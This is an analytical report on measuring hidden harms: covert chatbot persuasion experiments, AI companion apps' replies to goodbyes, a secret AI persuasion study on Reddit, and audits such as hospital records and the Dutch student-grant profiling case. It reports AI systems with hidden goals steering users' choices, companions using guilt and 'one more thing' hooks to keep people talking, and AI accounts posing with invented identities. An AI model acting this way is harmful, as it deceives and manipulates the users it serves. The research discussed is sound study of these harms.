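Surveys offer a rough check on these estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help them write, which makes the estimate of 90% a few months later plausible. In another survey, in early 2024, 9% of researchers reported frequent use for direct writing tasks, close to the 10% estimate for that year. But "signs of AI" can mean anything from a polished sentence to a paper written entirely by AI, and most of this use harms no one.

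The method assumes that people's own writing hasn't changed since ChatGPT was released. If scientists pick up the chatbots' favourite words from reading them, it will count some human text as AI text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* argues that such changes are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing, which was probably true in 2025 but will become harder to defend. For scam messages or fake reviews, an analyst would also need a collection from before 2022 that differs from today's only in the use of AI, which would be hard to find because fraudsters often change their stories. The method also can't tell whether AI wrote a particular text, so it could show that AI wrote half of a set of scam websites without helping anyone who was deceived by one.

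### What Meta could count

Companies sometimes make such estimates internally. In November 2025 Reuters published figures from internal documents of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (the articles are on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that each day it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, and that they encountered another 22 billion scam attempts that didn't involve paid ads, such as fake dating profiles. Its safety staff also estimated that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

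Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company had later found the true figure to be lower, because many of the advertisements were legitimate, but he declined to give the new figure. His objection is plausible, since wrongly flagged advertisements can easily inflate an estimate like this. The $16 billion also includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products, and the documents attribute about $7 billion a year to the higher-risk scam advertisements alone.

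Some of the documents suggest that other counts were too low. Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and its staff decided that only 23% violated the company's rules. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A count of rule violations would have missed more than three quarters of the examples the police considered scams.

The number of banned advertisers would be an even worse measure. Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is a fraudster, and the company bans only those above 95%. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a probability of 60%. Meta would ban none of them, but if the probabilities are accurate, about 600 are fraudsters. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of the total without determining which advertisers are fraudsters, much like the method for AI-written text. An outsider who sees only the bans can't do this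 calculation.

User reports are no substitute. Stone said reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, but that could also mean that people noticed or reported a smaller share of the scams, as with incident databases. According to a 2023 document, users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these.

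None of Meta's figures separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. The nearest category is scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a brand. These brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and some presumably featured deepfakes. The 15 billion figure also counts how many times advertisements were shown, and Meta's figures don't include how many people believed one and paid.

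The public learned of these estimates only because Reuters obtained the documents. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under European rules for researchers, and turned to test accounts after X refused. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says X also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

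## How can covert influence be measured?

Chat logs can't show what a user would have believed or bought without the chatbot. Successful manipulation usually leaves no trace in the user either, because the resulting preference feels like her own and can't be distinguished from one she would have had anyway.

In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, replacing a search page with a chatbot that promoted sponsored books raised the share of people who picked one from 22.4% to 61.2%. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the chatbot must have changed the choice of at least 39 in every hundred, but nobody can tell which ones. About 22 in a hundred would have picked a sponsored book anyway, so if the chatbot put nobody off, the chance that it swayed any particular person who picked one is about 63% (38.8 ÷ 61.2). When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing,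 40.7% picked a sponsored book, and the same calculation gives 45%. Any one of those people would therefore more likely than not have picked a sponsored book without the chatbot, even though it clearly affected the group.

A few people identify themselves as harmed, such as the Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted. To measure harm to everyone else, researchers have to compare groups.

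### People exposed times average change

The usual estimate of the total effect is

people exposed × average change per exposed person.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) has the best data for both numbers. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group got a version that argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

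Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert version had few chances to argue about basic income. After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of its users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Users still averaged only two or three such conversations, although the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on any topic. A company could make its chatbot raise the subject unprompted, but users would probably notice. People noticed in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about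 baseball and sinus treatments.

If a company covertly promoted a policy like this one through a chatbot with 10 million users, between 33% and 60% of them might be exposed. The 1-point effect is an average over all users of the covert version, including the 40% who never saw an argument. If it came entirely from the other 60%, the change per exposed person was 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 points. The 1-point effect has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7, so the change per exposed person could be anywhere from about −2.7 points (a backlash) to 6.2 points.

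| Change per exposed person | 3.3 million exposed | 6 million exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 points | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| 6.2 points | 200,000 | 370,000 |

The uncertainty about exposure less than doubles the estimate, while the uncertainty about the average change takes it from zero to nearly four times the middle value. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the average change, and reducing it would take a much larger experiment. To just distinguish a 1-point effect from zero, the experiment would have needed about 18,000 people at the end instead of 2,566.

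The covert experiment's 1-point effect already allows for people who were never exposed, so it applies to all 10 million users and gives an estimate of 100,000 changed minds. Applying it only to the 6 million exposed users gives 60,000, which is too low because it discounts for the unexposed users twice. Multiplying all 10 million users by the 21 points from the open conversation gives 2.1 million, 21 times the covert experiment's estimate, because it assumes that every user would sit through a political argument.

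### Do manipulative messages change more minds?

Counting manipulative messages would be much cheaper than running experiments on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such a count predicts the messages' effect, in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency, and gave the other only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group read cards that also argued for one side. Afterwards the researchers measured changes in belief and asked people to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

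In the policy discussions, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they had not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. On investments, the version told to manipulate more often strengthened a belief people already held, but it did not reverse more beliefs or get more people to stake their bonus. It reversed more beliefs only on supplements. The number of manipulative cues therefore does not reliably predict how many people are influenced.

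People who received appeals to fear or guilt moved less towards the model's goal, while those who read attacks on other groups tended to move more. The model may have used fear when people were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that frightening people backfires.

The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. The cards for supplements were unusually persuasive, so a chatbot that did no better may still have swayed many people. Results from one country also can't be assumed to hold in another, because results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

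Counting the cues is also difficult. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had two people label manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, and a language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11. Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to find cues, but they checked it against thousands of human labels and reported cue rates only for policy, where they had validated it.

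Sabour and colleagues measured harm more directly by inventing situations that each had one good option and three harmful ones. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with another person, 12.8% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after advice from a neutral agent, compared with 42.3% after advice from an agent with a hidden goal. The rate was similar (41.5%) when the agent with a hidden goal was also given a set of psychological tactics, which fits the finding that cues matter less than one might expect.

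The paper gives inconsistent figures for decisions about money. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden goal, while its results section gives 28.3% and 61.4%. The excess harm is therefore about 26 or 33 percentage points. Both are large, but the decisions were hypothetical, with no real money at stake.

### How many people notice?

In several experiments, researchers also asked participants whether they had noticed anything. The answers are direct evidence of how much a survey of victims would miss. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had a writing assistant that suggested words favouring one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35%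 of people who had written alone.

| Experiment | Kind of influence | Noticed | Same answer in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Advice on money, hidden goal | 13.2% | 0% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Advice on money, hidden goal and tactics | 28.9% | 0% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Emotional advice, hidden goal | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Emotional advice, hidden goal and tactics | 9.7% | 2.5% |
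| Salvi and colleagues | Book promotion | 22.3% | About 12% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Book promotion, concealed | 14.6% | About 12% |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | Suggestions that matched the writer's opinion | 10% | Not asked |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | Suggestions that contradicted it | 30% | Not asked |

The questions differed. Sabour and colleagues counted people who mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked, Salvi and colleagues asked directly about bias, and the writers rated whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Even so, between 70% and 92% of people in every row reported nothing wrong. A survey would miss at least that share, and probably more, because these people answered within minutes and a survey might cover the past year.

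The last column shows that simply scaling up the answers of people who noticed bias can mislead. The 12% for the search page follows from two figures that Salvi and colleagues published: 2.9% of search users' answers correctly identified promoted books when people who noticed no bias were counted as zero, and 24.4% did among those who reported bias. Those who reported bias were mostly guessing, since a fifth of all books were sponsored. If concealed sales chatbots replaced every search page in a country, the share of shoppers reporting bias would rise only from 12% to 14.6%, while the share picking a sponsored book would nearly double.

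People also misremember warnings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 people in the control group said they had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI, although the researchers had not shown them one.

Noticing is also least likely where the influence agrees with what people already think. The writers were three times as likely to notice biased suggestions that contradicted their opinion as ones that matched it. A survey would thus be particularly poor at finding chatbots that make existing opinions more extreme. (The researchers asked for people's original opinions only after the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too, so the comparison is approximate.)

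Dolan (2026) describes two newer experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The first had 1,485 participants and found that opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants again called the assistant balanced. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions, so a log of accepted suggestions would have missed the effect on this group.

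Even people who know about manipulation may not mention it to the chatbot. Smith and colleagues gave 238 people an interface that pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Only 4.6% of the participants' messages questioned the chatbot's motives. A researcher who searched chat logs for accusations would therefore find few, even from users who were warned.

### When a user says goodbye

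AI companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of them respond when a user wants to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified each reply by hand. For example, they counted saying "I exist solely for you" or ignoring the goodbye as manipulative.

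| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish, a wellness app. With all 1,200 replies included, the average would be 31%. Both averages weight each app equally, regardless of how many users it has.

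Estimating how many real conversations end with manipulation also requires knowing how often people say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of conversations and found a farewell in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them. Combined with the 37.4% of farewells that met with manipulation, this suggests that 4% to 9% of conversations include a manipulative goodbye. The share could be below 2% if everybody used Chai, or nearly 14% if everybody used PolyBuzz. This range is rough because none of the three collections came from the five apps that manipulated.

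The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who had to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and could leave after saying goodbye. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it sent another 3.6 messages and stayed another 98 seconds on average, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a polite farewell. The message ratio is large mainly because hardly anyone replies to a polite farewell.

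De Freitas and colleagues did not report what share of people noticed the manipulation, but they recorded how people reacted. Among those who kept talking, only about 4% responded negatively when the chatbot promised one more thing, compared with 33% when it described grabbing the user by the arm and refusing to let go. In a separate experiment, people who read the promise of one more thing rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but were no more inclined to abandon the app or warn others about it. Complaints would therefore mostly concern the arm-grabbing, which kept people for 63 seconds, rather than the promise of one more thing, which kept them longest.

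### The Reddit experiment

All these participants knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to measure persuasion among people who did not know they were being studied. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the original poster's mind, they can award it a "delta".

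From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts replied to 1,061 posts without disclosing that language models had written the replies. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. One gave the models only the post. Another also gave them the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and a language model picked the best. The account then published it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, to make the reply look human.

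Some replies included an invented life story. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these results for the 478 posts that their authors or the forum had not deleted:

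| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the author | 18.0% |
| AI with only the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% |

The researchers themselves told the forum's moderators about the experiment, "as part of a disclosure step in the study", and sent a draft of the results, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The moderators told the community in late April 2025 and called the experiment unauthorised (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their announcement).

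The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study and that one of them had read every comment before it was posted. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the moderators called the study "psychological manipulation", and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was issuing formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch.

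The researchers are right that consent can change what an experiment measures, since people who expect persuasion may resist it. But the people they deceived were on a forum that promised human opponents, and some of the invented stories concerned sexual violence. Velez and colleagues later showed that researchers can hide a persuasive message in months of ordinary use by people who have at least agreed to use a research chatbot. That design can't reproduce an argument between strangers, but it makes it harder to argue that experimenting without consent was necessary.

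The experiment's findings are also open to dispute. The analysis lost more than half of the posts to deletion. If none of those would have led to a delta, the overall AI rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%, still more than twice the rate for ordinary users. The comparison with people has a more serious weakness, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human writers. Ordinary comments include quick, low-effort remarks, whereas each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with the forum's most successful debaters, and two of the three AI methods still did better than 96% of them.

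The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of arguing well from the effect of lying. A person who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor might also have earned more deltas. Profiling the author made no clear difference, since 18.0% and 16.8% are well within each other's margins of error. People award deltas publicly, in a forum for those who want to hear the other side, so the same replies would probably change fewer minds elsewhere.

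The researchers also report that no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. If each of the 1,061 replies had the same independent chance of prompting such an accusation, the 3/n rule puts that chance below 0.3%. This bound applies only to accusations, because someone who suspected a bot could have stopped reading without saying so.

### Paid participants and short experiments

Most people in these experiments were paid for their attention, which seems to matter a great deal. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into a persuasive conversation. Their own participants were also paid, and used the chatbot more than many people would, so the effect in ordinary life could be even smaller. But people may trust a chatbot they have used for years more than one they have used for twelve weeks. Shopping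 also differs from politics, because a customer who asks a chatbot for a book has already started the conversation a seller needs to persuade them.

Participants might also change their answers to please the researchers. In the 2023 writing experiment, only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please probably explains little of the shift.

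Many studies measure opinions immediately after a conversation, but the effect may soon fade. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. Eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income, meanwhile, produced no clear build-up from week to week. An estimate of influence on opinions should therefore state how long after exposure it applies. Persistence matters much less for a purchase or a bank transfer, because the money has gone even if the person changes her mind the next day.

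An experiment with one persuader also leaves out rivals. During an election, a voter who hears one side from a chatbot will hear the other from friends, advertisements and perhaps another chatbot. The eight-week experiment included some competing influences, since participants went on with their lives, but few politicians were talking about basic income at the time. Competition doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people manipulated. If one chatbot moves 100,000 people towards a policy and another moves 100,000 away from it, the average change is zero, although 200,000 people have changed their minds. The average is enough to estimate the effect on an election result, but it gives only a minimum for the number of victims.

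### Persuasion or manipulation?

A change of mind isn't harmful in itself, and some of these participants may have heard a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the effect of manipulative cues from that of honest reasons. The 21 points from the open conversation about basic income shouldn't count as manipulation without further evidence either.

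Researchers can fix the right answer in advance for a made-up product, as Sabour and colleagues did, but not for a political opinion. Another method is to tell a random half of the participants what the chatbot is doing, and treat the difference in how far the two groups move as the part of the influence that depends on concealment. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Those without a warning interface moved 15.3 points towards that goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with one. The group without the warning still gave the chatbot 5.02 out of 7 for good intentions.

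The 12-point difference is more informative than the 15.3-point figure because participants discussed statements they had initially rated as doubtful, and low scores tend to rise on a second rating whatever happens in between. There was also no group with an honest chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the change came from ordinary advice.

Disclosure doesn't always make such a difference. Salvi and colleagues warned some people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, but 55.5% still picked one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% without a warning. In the second of the newer writing experiments that Dolan describes, warning people about the biased suggestions did not reduce the shift. An honest argument would also still persuade people after disclosure, so by this test the suggestions might count as ordinary persuasion. But people may equally be unable to correct for a bias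 they know about, and comparing people who were warned with people who weren't can't show which explanation is right.

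## Can random inspection and official records reveal hidden profiling?

An inspector who can open the files of a particular agency or employer may be able to find out what it has done to the public. Experiments can't establish this, because they measure how a chatbot affects volunteers. If the inspector picks the files at random, victims who noticed nothing are as likely to be in the sample as those who complained.

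The inspector can scale up the result, as with a sample of a chatbot's outputs. If a company's software rejected 50,000 job applicants last year, and 20 of 400 randomly chosen files contain an error that kept the applicant from getting an interview, such errors affected between about 1,400 and 3,600 applicants. But the calculation works only if the files contain evidence of the error and the inspector recognises it.

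### Harm in hospital records

Patients often can't tell whether their illness or their treatment caused an infection or a long hospital stay. In *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 795 randomly selected patients at three large American hospitals. Reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and then investigated whether the treatment had harmed the patient. A doctor had to confirm each case.

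This review found 354 cases of harm. An automated search of the diagnostic codes that hospitals record at discharge found 35, and the hospitals' own staff had reported four. About a third of admissions involved some harm, although all three hospitals had invested heavily in safety. (The definition included harm that nobody could have prevented, so these were not all mistakes.)

The three counts add up to exactly 393, the total for all methods combined. Either no two methods found the same case, which would be surprising, or the researchers credited each case to only one method. Staff may therefore have reported more than four cases. But a separate check at one of the hospitals, which used everything on file about the same patients, found that staff reports had identified none of the harmed patients, while the trigger method had identified 94.9% and raised no false alarms.

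The inspector general of the US health department has done similar studies of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that these systems had captured only 14% of harm. HHS OIG's newer *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* traced individual cases that an earlier record review had found. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these cases, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The hospitals had missed 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%.

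That leaves 94 cases, or 35%, that the hospitals had definitely captured. The rise from 14% may not reflect better reporting, because the newer study also counted cases captured by other surveillance systems. Official rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to an outside authority, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. An official who relied on those reports would have learned of about 2% of the 266 cases.

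### What inspectors miss

Tax authorities have a similar problem with their own inspectors. A random tax audit doesn't need an informant, but the auditor may still overlook undeclared income, especially cash. Around 1990 the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a correction called detection-controlled estimation, which the American tax authority has used to adjust the results of its random audits. It starts from the same relationship that applies to incident databases:

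share found = share occurring × share detected.

When inspectors find violations in 6% of files, the true share could be 6% if they miss none, or 60% if they miss nine in ten. Differences between inspectors help to distinguish these possibilities. In this invented example, three inspectors each receive 1,000 randomly assigned files.

| Inspector | Violations found | Share detected if A misses nothing | Share detected if A misses half |
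|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 60 | 75% | 37.5% |
| C | 40 | 50% | 25% |

Because the files were assigned at random, each inspector's pile should contain about the same number of violations. B therefore detects about three quarters as many as A, and C about half as many. Together the inspectors found 180 violations. The 3,000 files contain 240 if A misses nothing and 480 if A misses half.

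The inspectors' findings are the same in both cases, so an analyst can tell the cases apart only by assuming how good the best inspector is. The full method uses one equation for who breaks the rules and another for what makes an inspector likely to notice, such as experience. The analyst still has to assume a mathematical form for both equations, and that assumption partly determines the answer.

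The comparison also fails if A receives the most suspicious files or finds more violations only by being too strict. An agency could test its inspectors by mixing in files whose correct answers it already knows. No correction helps with a violation that leaves no trace in any file, because no inspector can detect it.

### The collapse of an audit firm

A sudden change in scrutiny can serve the same purpose as differences between inspectors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) studies the fall of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. After a fraud scandal at its client Enron late that year, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched those companies for the next big scandal. The paper counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001,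 so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them.

They assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients. In that case,

share normally detected = rate revealed at other companies ÷ rate revealed at former Andersen clients.

For example, if fraud came to light at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, a third of fraud would normally be detected. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is about a third, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. They calculate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before a verdict.

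The estimate's weakest assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with. If fraud had been 1.5 times as common among them, about half of all fraud would normally be detected, and the 10% estimate would fall to less than 7%. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of such a difference, although four of the measures cover only misconduct that somebody eventually caught. If the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients missed some fraud, even more must normally stay hidden, so the researchers call their estimate a lower bound.

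A similar comparison could work for hiring software if a court suddenly opened the files of one vendor's customers. Those customers would need to resemble other employers, and researchers would have to look only at decisions made before the case began.

### The Dutch student grants

DUO, a Dutch government agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents and checks whether they do. From 2012 to 2023 it gave every recipient a risk score. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, describes how the score was calculated. The formula combined points for age and distance from the parents' address, then multiplied the result by a factor for the type of education, from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those on the lowest vocational courses. This was a fixed formula rather than AI, but an AI score could produce the same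 pattern.

DUO's staff worked through the lists, mostly from high scores to low, and chose which students investigators would visit. The criteria had been public since 2012, in court rulings and letters to parliament, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO of possible bias.

In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students (97.6%) represented by lawyers in disputes with DUO had a migration background. This figure covers only students whom DUO had accused and who had found a lawyer. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, that DUO couldn't check the figure because it held no data that directly showed students' origins.

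The accounting firm PwC tried to avoid this problem by comparing neighbourhoods. According to a letter from the education ministry, Ministerie van OCW, PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked students in areas with many residents of migrant origin more often than the risk profile would predict. Algorithm Audit had decided against using public postcode statistics because students may differ from their neighbours.

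The decisive evidence came from linking two sets of records. DUO sent data on more than 300,000 students to Statistics Netherlands, which had information on where they and their parents were born. The statistics office returned only totals for groups, rounded to the nearest ten, so the results did not identify any student's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these figures for students who were receiving the grant in February 2014:

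| Group | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high risk score. Staff were 6.2 times as likely to select them for a visit, and they were 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse.

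The formula didn't use origin, but students on the lowest vocational courses and those living near their parents more often had a non-European background. The staff's selection then widened the gap. Their instructions excluded student houses and drew attention to students who lived with relatives. This may explain part of the increase, but Algorithm Audit did not investigate the cause.

The study also gives 2,810 as the number of students selected, but its figures by risk category add up to 3,180. The other 370 were probably students investigators never managed to visit. That would fit the first report's finding of misuse in 38.9% of targeted cases, since 1,240 is 39% of 3,180.

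### What the random checks could measure

For 2014, DUO and government auditors also checked a random sample of 387 recipients and found misuse in 3.6% of cases. At that rate, there would be about 9,000 cases among all 248,650 recipients, with a 95% range from roughly 4,400 to 13,600. The targeted checks had caught 1,240, or about one in seven of the estimated total.

This sample measured misuse that students were hiding from DUO. Nobody had drawn a sample to test whether DUO was treating students fairly, and this one was too small to help much. It probably included about 85 students with a non-European background, and at the average rate, about three cases of misuse would be expected among them. To reliably detect a difference between 3% and 6%, the auditors would have needed about 750 students from each group.

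The targeted visits found misuse by about 60% of the students with a non-European background and 16% of the others. This gap does not clear DUO of bias, even though officials who picked on a group without good reason should find less misuse there, because the share found depends on how investigators detected misuse as well as how often it occurred. Investigators may have looked harder at some students, or concluded more readily that they were cheating, and Algorithm Audit could not examine bias in the visits.

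Random checks burden people who have done nothing wrong, who made up about 96% of the students in the random sample, compared with about 61% in the targeted checks. Regulators who want to measure profiling can avoid much of this burden by reading the files for a random sample of an agency's decisions instead of visiting people's homes.

### Profiled, wrongly selected or harmed

The number of students DUO's system affected depends on what counts as being affected. The system profiled all 248,650 recipients in the 2014 data and gave 42,800 of them a high score. Investigators visited 2,810 and found no misuse in 1,570 cases.

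Those 1,570 are one possible count of wrongly selected students. Another is the number whom DUO would not have selected if it had treated the groups equally. If investigators had visited students with a non-European background at the same rate as students of Dutch origin, they would have visited about 290 of them instead of about 1,780. The difference is roughly 1,500 visits, some of them to students who had misused the grant. Nobody can tell which students account for the difference, just as nobody can tell which buyers a sales chatbot may have swayed.

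Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) repeats the Dutch government's finding that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, meaning that apparently neutral criteria had disadvantaged some groups. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority reached the same conclusion. In November 2024 the government decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. According to a later letter from Ministerie van OCW, it did so because DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully.

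About 10,000 current and former students were due to get money back, at an expected cost of €61 million, according to Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). Because the government reversed every such penalty, this group includes students of Dutch origin and probably students who had broken the rules. It leaves out students whom investigators visited without finding anything, even if the visit frightened them or embarrassed them in front of the neighbours, because they had no penalty to reverse.

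In 2026 the government also accepted that the state was liable for damage from the unlawful checks (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). It planned to pay €2,000 to students whom DUO had fined (Boomsma, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, 2026). A flat payment avoids having to establish each student's loss, but the compensation then can't be used to estimate the total harm.

The Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist, known as FSV, of suspected fraudsters without telling the people on it. If a copy of such a list survives, investigators can easily count the people on it, but to count those it harmed, they would have to trace which officials consulted the list, what they decided, and whether they would have decided differently without it.

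### The New York re-check

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an assessment of how well this enforcement worked.

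When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect complaints line would have missed applicants who didn't know that software had assessed them.

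The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the quality of the bias audits and the independence of those who conducted them. If all 17 are real and the state missed nothing, the department detected about 6% of the violations.

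Both conditions are doubtful. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to fully investigate the potential violations, so how many were real is unknown. One company may also account for several potential violations, so the figures don't show that more than half of the companies broke the law.

In any case, the result can't be extended to all employers, because the 32 companies were not a random sample. They were drawn from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union about companies that had published bias audits. An employer that ignored the law and published nothing could not have been included. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of them reportedly use such software.

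Some of the missing companies may be complying. Some may not hire in the city, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. To find out how many companies are breaking the law, inspectors would need to pick employers at random from a general business register and ask each one what software it uses and how.

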